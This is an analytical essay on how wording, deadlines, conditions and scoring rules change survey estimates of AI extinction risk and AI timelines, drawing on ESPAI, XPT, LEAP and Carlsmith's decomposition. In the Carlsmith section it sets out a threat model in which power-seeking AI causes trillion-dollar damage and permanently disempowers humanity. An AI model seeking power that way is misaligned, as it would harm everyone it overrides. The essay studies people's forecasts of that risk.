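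Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some forms produce more accurate answers than others. Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data, and the institute doesn't seem to have published the final results. Even if one form were clearly the most accurate, it might not be the most accurate for questions about extinction. Someone who has never looked up the risk from lightning may be as unsure of it as of the risk from AI, but the lightning risk is much easier to estimate because there are records of it.

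The dispute resurfaced in late 2025, when the institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a group of experts about AI. A critic cited the 750,000-fold difference as a reason to distrust the panel's questions. An institute researcher replied that measuring tiny probabilities is a special problem, separate from the general effect of wording, and said that LEAP would test framing and ways of collecting answers. No results from these tests appear to be public. Many of LEAP's questions concern events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. The choice of format probably matters less for these, because few people who would answer 30% would answer 1 in a million when asked for "1 in X".

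### Whether the order of risks survives

If a new format divided every answer by the same number, the order of the risks and the ratios between them would stay the same. The public's medians came fairly close to this, with extinction from any cause rated 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in percentages and twice as likely in the "1 in X" form. But extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI, so it should get the higher estimate in any format, and the order would have been informative only if it had reversed.

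Fischhoff and MacGregor's results are better evidence because their study compared separate causes of death. People ranked the causes in much the same order whichever question they answered, even though the death rates implied by their answers differed greatly between questions. Most people know that cancer is deadlier than mumps without knowing the death rate for either. It is less certain that they have a comparable sense of which threats to humanity are worse.

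Polls of the public suggest that some answer formats can hide a ranking of risks that others reveal. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI. When YouGov offered verbal answers in a 2023 poll, 70% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, compared with 44% for AI. In the same year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. These polls used different samples and set no deadline, so the format may not be the only reason for the contrast. But percentages can easily conceal a difference between small risks, because a person who would answer 0.8% for one risk and 0.2% for another if pressed for decimals may write 1% for both.

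People rank the risks differently again when asked how they would spend money. The XPT's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, at 4% against 2.13%. But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. Funding priorities can differ from probability rankings without contradiction, since someone can think an AI catastrophe is less likely and still believe that work on AI risk gets too little money.

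A government choosing where to spend its next million on safety could manage with a rough ranking of the risks and some idea of what the money would achieve. To decide how much to spend in total, it needs to know how large the risks are, and the answers differ most between formats on size. Karger advises people who use such forecasts in calculations to allow for more uncertainty, because the numbers may partly reflect how the organisers asked the question. Taken literally, the public's answers would require a range from 5% down to 1 in 15 million. Whether a programme is worth its cost could depend on which end of that range is closer to the truth.

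## Wording experiments in surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has included randomised wording experiments since 2016. The research group AI Impacts sends it to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. These respondents know the technology, but they were not chosen for a record of accurate forecasts.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered each $50, and got answers from 2,778, or 15% of those with working addresses. Most respondents took about 15 minutes. The organisers had asked only for "current best guesses" in the introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. XPT participants spent far longer on their forecasts, so wording may affect their answers less.

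The organisers showed each person a random selection of the questions. For several topics, they also wrote two or three versions of a question and randomly chose who saw which. Only a quarter of respondents answered one of the extinction questions, and critics suspected that the rest had skipped it. Grace (2025) replied in *FAQ* that the others had received a different version, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

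### Asking for a probability or for a date

The organisers worded their questions about when AI would reach various milestones in two ways. In the fixed-years version, people gave the probability of reaching a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until the chance of reaching it would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person got the same version throughout.

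A consistent person gives matching answers to both versions, because both sets of answers come from a single curve of probability against time. Take a researcher who is forecasting when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose this researcher's curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. In the fixed-probabilities version, the researcher writes 5, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-years version, the same researcher has to write 50% for 20 years, something between 10% and 50% for 10 years, and something between 50% and 90% for 40 years. (For this milestone the last date was 40 years away instead of 50, because of a mistake in an early round that the organisers kept for consistency.)

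The 5, 20 and 50 years are the real medians from the fixed-probabilities group, tabulated from the raw data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). If framing had no effect, the fixed-years group would have given a median of 50% for 20 years. Its median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. It also gave 10% for 10 years, while the other group reached 10% at 5 years. At both the 10% and 50% points, the fixed-years group put the milestone twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities group.

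Using medians doesn't explain the gap. Anyone who expects the chance to reach 50% within 20 years must also give at least 50% when asked about 20 years. If half of one group holds this view, about half of a randomly chosen second group should too.

Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting a full curve to each person's answers. The group forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group (837 people) and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group (875 people). The wording also affected forecasts of when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. Half of the fixed-years group thought there was at most a 50% chance of this by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% before then.

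The gap has appeared in every published round. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) called the two versions logically equivalent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, but found that respondents to the 2016 survey answered them differently on every question about timing. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, and it appeared among specialists answering questions about their own field.

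The cause is unclear. A pull towards equal shares doesn't explain it well, because it wouldn't change the answer of someone who believes the chance is 50% within 20 years. Anchoring on zero would fit better. If people start from "no chance" when giving a probability and from "now" when giving a date, and adjust too little, their probabilities will be too low and their dates too early. The milestone would then look distant in the first case and close in the second. No experiment in the survey tests this idea.

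Some people also misunderstood the questions. The organisers discarded 117 answers from people who had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over time, because the three probabilities in each of these answers added up to 100%. These people may have been dividing 100% among the three dates, which would make their forecasts too late. But the organisers analysed nearly 18,000 answers, so mistakes this rare can't account for a twofold gap.

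It is also unclear which version is more accurate. The 2016 survey's ten-year deadlines passed in mid-2026, so researchers could now check the two groups' forecasts for some of its 32 narrower milestones. But if AI progressed faster than almost everyone expected, the version that produces earlier dates would look more accurate even if it did not measure respondents' beliefs any better.

The XPT's extinction questions also had fixed dates. If the same effect applies to extinction, asking forecasters for the year by which the risk reaches 1% would make the danger seem closer than asking for the risk by 2100. That is a guess, because ESPAI's dated questions were about AI capabilities, and most of the probabilities were far larger.

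### How the organisers combine the answers

To get a single forecast from both versions, the organisers turn each person's three answers into a curve. They use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. If a person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the organisers choose the curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

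(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The organisers then average the probabilities from everyone's curves for each year, giving the two versions equal weight. For the task milestone, the average reached 50% after 24 years, which gives the published date of 2047. This differs from the midpoint of 17 and 34 years because they average probabilities, not dates.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent in Adamczewski's analysis gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but the group forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that matched every answer exactly.

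The averaging rule made more difference. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean lowered the probabilities for early years and raised them for late years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. AI Impacts recommended the reanalysis to its readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) and pointed them to the open code, which anyone can use to try other rules.

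Averaging the two versions gives a stable number to compare between rounds, but it doesn't remove the bias. The combined forecast is ten years too early if the fixed-years answers are the better measure of belief, and seven years too late if the fixed-probabilities answers are.

### Every task or every occupation

The organisers also asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. The task question was about when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

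The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks, based on 1,714 people, and in 2116 for occupations, based on 774. One change of wording was therefore worth 69 years, more than five times the 13 years by which the task forecast had moved since 2022. The raw medians show the gap without any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for occupations) |
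|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Every occupation | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% |

Asked about the next 20 years, the typical researcher gave tasks a 30% chance and occupations a 2% chance.

Adamczewski's rerun of the organisers' method gave a date of 2110 for occupations, but the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in October 2025, still has 2116. The discrepancy matters little because the group forecast rises so slowly that a shift of a few percentage points can move the 50% date by years. In the rerun, the forecast reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%.

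The questions about tasks and occupations aren't equivalent, so different answers aren't necessarily a sign of confusion. But if an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Occupations could then be fully automated before machines can do every task, or at the same time, but not after. A consistent person would therefore give occupations at least as high a probability as tasks for any given year, whereas respondents gave occupations a lower one.

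Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same paper, suggested several ways in which respondents might still have had good reasons for their answers. Only the people answering about tasks had to assume that human science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it respondents would have to be very gloomy. The forecast gives tasks a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed, while the chance for occupations by then is below 20%. If occupations consist of tasks, then:

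chance for occupations ≥ 50% × chance of no disruption

The left-hand side is below 20% only if the chance of no disruption is below 40%, so respondents would, on average, have to put the chance of a major disruption to science before 2047 above 60%.

The preceding questions may have mattered more. People in the occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. After that, it would have been hard to give an earlier date for all occupations together. Nobody asked the other group to think of the hardest task. The organisers could test this explanation by asking half of the occupation group only the final question.

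Respondents may also have read "occupations" and "tasks" differently. After testing the questions in interviews, the organisers suspected that some people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Others may have forecast when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction. If so, the answers are consistent, but a reader who takes 2047 as the date when machines will be able to do everything is relying on a definition that some respondents didn't use.

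Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing one forecast that gives the two questions equal weight, and gets a 50% date of 2073 by taking medians. The organisers already average across the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, so they can't object to averaging in principle, but those versions have the same correct answer. If respondents had different events in mind when they read "tasks" and "occupations", 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

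### Three questions about extinction

In 2023 the organisers asked nearly everyone who finished the survey one of three questions about the worst outcome. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the time limit:

| Version | Cause named in the question | Time limit | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
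|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | The next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Researchers' mean probability for a disaster within 100 years was slightly lower than their mean for a disaster at any time. This is consistent, because a disaster within 100 years can't be more likely than one at any time. The small difference could mean that researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or that they paid little attention to the time limit.

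The median answer to the question about extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for the general question about extinction from advances in AI. These results are in the wrong order, because the general question covers loss of control as well as other routes, such as people deliberately using AI to kill.

No researcher saw more than one version, so none contradicted themselves. But because the versions were assigned at random, we can check whether they could all have been consistent. If every researcher would give the control version a probability no higher than the general one, the control group's mean and median should be no higher than the general group's, apart from chance. The control group's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once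 in 100 surveys. The much smaller 2022 sample showed the same pattern. So at least some researchers would probably give inconsistent answers to the two questions, or understand them in ways the organisers didn't intend.

The wording may change only a few people's answers. People favour round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% in the general group and 51% in the control group. The median would double if about four people in every hundred answered below 10% to the general wording but 10% or more to the control wording, even if everyone else gave the same answer to both.

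Support theory could explain the inconsistency. "Inability to control" describes a specific way for things to go wrong, which may bring more evidence to mind than "future AI advances" does. Alternatively, some people may have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, and a higher answer to that question would be reasonable. Survey designers could help separate the two explanations by showing the same people both versions side by side and asking those who gave a higher probability for the control version to explain why.

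Grace uses the narrower versions to set a minimum for the general risk, arguing that if the median researcher gives at least 5% to a disaster within 100 years, researchers must think the risk over all time is at least 5%. This assumes that people answer consistently across versions. The same reasoning would imply a median of at least 10% for the general risk when applied to the control version, but the people who answered the general question had a median of 5%. That median is enough to support Grace's conclusion of at least 5% without the argument.

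### One outcome among five

All respondents also answered an earlier question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, as in the general version, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2%. The lower mean is surprising because "extremely bad" seems to cover more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that such machines would exist.

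The physicians in Tel Aviv also gave high probabilities when they judged one outcome in isolation, so the layout of the question may be responsible. In the simple model of a belief mixed with an equal share, that share is 20% for five outcomes and 50% for a single event. If w is its weight, the two means give:

9 = (1 − w) × belief + w × 20

16.2 = (1 − w) × belief + w × 50

The solution is a weight of 24% on an even split and an average belief of about 5.5%. The model can't be true of every respondent, because that weight alone would make every answer at least 12%, and more than half of the general group answered less than 10%. It could still be roughly right on average if a minority of people who had no idea answered close to 50%, which would raise the mean while leaving the median at 5%.

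Some wording changes make no detectable difference. The organisers asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, and showed half of them an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost identical answers. Respondents chose among five verbal options from "much less" to "much more" and probably already had an opinion, whereas few people have a probability of extinction in mind before they are asked.

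### What a researcher means by 5%

Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% really mean something far smaller, a possibility raised by the public's answers to the "1 in X" form. Someone whose true estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a stand-in for a tiny probability.

These are good arguments against rounding as the explanation, but they would have applied equally well to the public, whose median for extinction was also 5% until the answer format changed. Grace also replies that researchers have seen such a drop only once, as far as Grace knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Both points are fair, but they don't show how AI researchers would answer in the "1 in X" format.

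Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates, the researchers who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI should give the lowest ones. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The comparison therefore can't show how further thought would change everyone else's answers.

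Even if the researchers meant 5% literally, it isn't clear which outcome they had in mind. The organisers included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity. Grace concedes that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the 5% is for extinction itself. Some respondents wrote comments about other dangers, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those. News reports that describe the result as a 5% "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely the typical respondent thinks extinction is.

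## Changing the event, the condition or the way an answer is scored

Surveys about "the risk from AI" can ask about different events, set different deadlines, or tell people to assume that someone will build advanced AI. These questions aren't equivalent, so even a forecaster whose beliefs stay the same should give them different numbers.

### One set of beliefs, twelve correct answers

Imagine a forecaster who pictures 1,000 equally likely futures. Someone builds advanced AI by 2050 in 400 of them, and by 2100 in 800. In 120 of those 800, AI does enormous harm by 2100, in one of four ways:

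| What happens | Futures, by 2050 | Futures, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control for good and humanity dies out | 2 | 10 |
| AI takes control for good and more than 10% of people die within five years, but not everyone | 4 | 20 |
| AI takes control for good and few people die | 10 | 50 |
| People use AI to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, but the survivors recover and stay in control | 12 | 40 |

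The forecaster can answer a survey question by counting futures. Catastrophe by 2100 happens in 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 futures, or 7%. Permanent disempowerment happens in 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 futures, or 8%. If the question says to assume that someone builds advanced AI by 2100, the forecaster divides the 80 futures by 800 instead of 1,000 and answers 10% instead of 8%.

| Outcome caused by AI | By 2050 | By 2050, if advanced AI exists by then | By 2100 | By 2100, if advanced AI exists by then |
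|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Catastrophe | 1.8% | 4.5% | 7% | 8.75% |
| Permanent disempowerment, including extinction | 1.6% | 4% | 8% | 10% |

The highest of these twelve figures is 50 times the lowest. The deadline also changes the order of the outcomes, since catastrophe is more likely than disempowerment by 2050 but less likely by 2100.

The XPT asked about extinction and catastrophe, while ESPAI asked about extinction and disempowerment together. This forecaster would answer 1% to the XPT's question about extinction by 2100 and at least 8% to ESPAI's general question, which had no deadline. That gap is as large as the one between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters, even though both answers reflect the same person's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the XPT's definition of catastrophe for LEAP's 2026 questions, but in another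 project it asked about the next thousand years.

A conditional forecast can also stay the same while the unconditional one changes. Suppose the forecaster reads impressive news about AI and now expects advanced AI by 2050 in 800 of 1,000 futures instead of 400, but thinks it is no more dangerous than before. The chance of extinction by 2050 doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, while the chance of extinction given advanced AI stays at 0.5%. If two surveys questioned this person before and after the news, only the one asking for the unconditional forecast would record a change.

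### A forecast built from six steps

Some forecasters divide the path to a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results, which is called decomposition. Carlsmith (2021) used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

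Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, later paid Good Judgment Inc. to put the same six steps to superforecasters. Carlsmith published their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
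| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
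| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith regards the 5% as a lower limit, because AI could seize power in ways that don't fit all six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for those.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Modest changes would have been enough, since raising the first five steps to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% brings the product to just over 10%. Carlsmith had also written in 2021 that the central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which arguments came to mind. The new figure is therefore only just outside that range, although Carlsmith presents it as a real change of view.

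Twelve invited reviewers who read the same argument gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The lowest figure is so low mainly because that reviewer gave two of the steps probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. The organisers had asked for only "a loose sense" of each person's view (*Alignment report reviewer questions*), so the exact figures don't mean much. Dividing the question into steps clearly didn't make the reviewers agree, but it did show where they disagreed.

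The superforecasters thought the first three steps were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Carlsmith points out that the last step is largely a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad a future under AI control would be. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5% without any change in what they expected to happen.

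Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the chance they gave the first of Carlsmith's steps. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to justify the gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 2.4% chance that both happen. Asked for a total for Carlsmith's six steps by 2070, the superforecasters said 1%. A journalist could therefore quote the same group as putting the risk at 1%, 2.4% or 6%.

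### Whether multiplying steps makes risks look too small

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters who multiply the probabilities of a long list of steps usually get an answer that is too low. The main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. Once Trump had got through four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

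One surprising success can't show that the method is biased, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's reasons are more persuasive than the example. People may overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, which lowers the combined probability further with each step. In a calculation from *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, five steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, while five at 80% give about a third.

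Yudkowsky's main concern is that people don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step now has an 82% chance. After both, the third has an 89% chance. The correct calculation is:

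50% × 82% × 89% ≈ 36%

The forecaster who forgets to update gets about a third of the right answer.

Multiplying is valid in itself, since the product of properly conditional probabilities is exactly the chance that every step happens. Carlsmith anticipated the objection and replied that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. To check for bias, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this is a weak test, because someone used to the six-step version and trying to be consistent will probably reach the same total.

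Jeff Kaufman also defended the method, after Yudkowsky criticised his many-step estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

A better test is to compare the product of each person's step probabilities with that person's direct estimate of the overall probability. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave step probabilities that multiply to 44% but an overall probability of 65%, which fits Yudkowsky's concern. Most of the other reviewers gave overall probabilities that match their products. They probably got these by multiplying, so their answers don't show what they would have said if asked directly.

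The superforecasters' overall median of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This isn't necessarily more evidence of bias, because the same gap can appear when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One says 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But each person's two estimates multiply to 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating directly, but Carlsmith's summary doesn't report how many said yes.

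Other critics objected to the choice of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called 5% "much too low" and thought that survival, not disaster, needed many things to go right. Eli Lifland similarly argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a safe state instead of how it could avoid catastrophe. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps gets 26% for the outcome they lead to, so the risk is 26% if that outcome is disaster and 74% if it is safety.

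Listing many separate routes to disaster can instead raise the answer, as in the unpacking experiments. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the estimate for each route may look reasonable on its own, but small overestimates add up.

### How a forecast vote share became a probability

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed LEAP's panellists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI is a useful assistant in the "slow" scenario, an effective collaborator in the "moderate" one, and matches or surpasses the best human workers in the "rapid" one. The institute asked the panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

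*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that the researchers had not asked the experts for a probability. A pollster who is sure that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-way race, for example, would put the candidate's chance of winning at about zero, not 45%.

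A panellist's forecast of the vote depends on two things: how likely rapid progress is, and how well the future panel will recognise it. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The average vote share to expect is:

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 10% × 90% + 90% × 15%, or 22.5%. That forecast would be close to the published average, even though the panellist thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as the original report implied.

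If a is 90%, a vote share of 23% implies that p, the chance of rapid progress, is 26% when b is zero, 11% when b is 15%, and 4% when b is 20%. The institute didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can work out p from the answers.

The best forecast of the vote depends on how the organisers score it. The panellist in the example expects a vote of 15% in nine cases out of ten and 90% in the other. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 22.5%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is the median, 15%. According to one of the critics, LEAP uses squared errors, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

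Within about three weeks of publication, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but one superforecaster who took part admitted misreading it, and others may have done the same, since the scenarios filled more than two pages. The published 23% could therefore average vote-share forecasts from some people with probabilities from others. Karger argued that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and the critic who wrote most about it agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

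### Why the institute asks people to predict a panel

A metaprediction is a forecast of what other people will say, like those the XPT's organisers paid for. It lets organisers reward accuracy even when people will disagree about what happened. For example, no official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid", but the institute can count the votes for each description.

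Karger also argued that a metaprediction can be more informative than a personal opinion. A stubborn panellist, Bob, might call progress rapid whatever happens. His own vote in 2030 would be useless, but he may still forecast everyone else's votes well, and the institute can pay him for doing so. But a single number mixes Bob's beliefs about AI with his beliefs about the panel. A 50% forecast could come from someone who expects most panellists to agree but thinks either verdict is equally likely, or from someone who expects the panel to split evenly.

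The XPT's organisers avoided this confusion by publishing participants' own beliefs, whereas the LEAP question collected only the metaprediction. In another question in the same LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues asked directly for the probability that AI would reach various levels of impact by 2040, from "technology of the month" to an event that changes the fate of the planet. They said they would never score the answers, and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. This question measures belief more directly, but gives people less reason to be accurate.

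One critic suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario and for a forecast of the vote if that scenario happens. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the second.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a panel verdict in a way that did produce a probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The answer still depends on how the panel judges AI, but more than half of the panellists will either agree or not, so the percentage can only mean the probability that they do.

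The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did, and the median expert's answer was 2050. Multiplying that conditional 50% by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives about a 40% chance of a majority agreeing by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, or 60% without it. A straight line between the two dates puts the unconditional 50% point at around 2057. A reader who overlooked the condition would therefore think AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, about seven years too early.

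### A slow scenario that some people found too fast

LEAP's critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. Panellists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots in that scenario can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. One critic thought the scenario had less than a 0.1% chance of coming true by the end of 2030, and suspected that such an ambitious starting point raised people's expectations.

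A member of the research team replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that fit best, even if it did not come true in every detail. Someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". The researchers also acknowledged in the instructions that some abilities might advance faster than others. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities, which other LEAP questions covered better.

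This answers the complaint that sceptics had nothing to choose, but not the concern about anchoring. Experiments on dividing possibilities into categories suggest that a fourth option, such as "less than slow", would have taken some votes from the other three. The institute could test this by offering the fourth option to half of a new group.

The slow scenario no longer looks very ambitious for software. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. But forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted that a reliable household robot would arrive in 2032.

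Some panellists thought in 2025 that AI had already reached the slow scenario. If progress had stopped then, they would have chosen "slow", as would the critic who thought the scenario almost impossible by 2030, and the institute would have counted the panellists and the critic as agreeing.

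## Asking the same people again

Asking the same people the same question twice rules out changes in wording or in who was asked as reasons for a different answer. The difference could still come from a real change of opinion, random variation, or both. People may also repeat their first answer because they remember it.

### An hour at Harvard

The shortest interval between two surveys was about an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of Carlsmith's critics, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public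 Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

The survey used ESPAI's general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can only move in steps of 20 points in the middle of this scale. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

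People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in the last row could easily be due to chance. Participants also reported their familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

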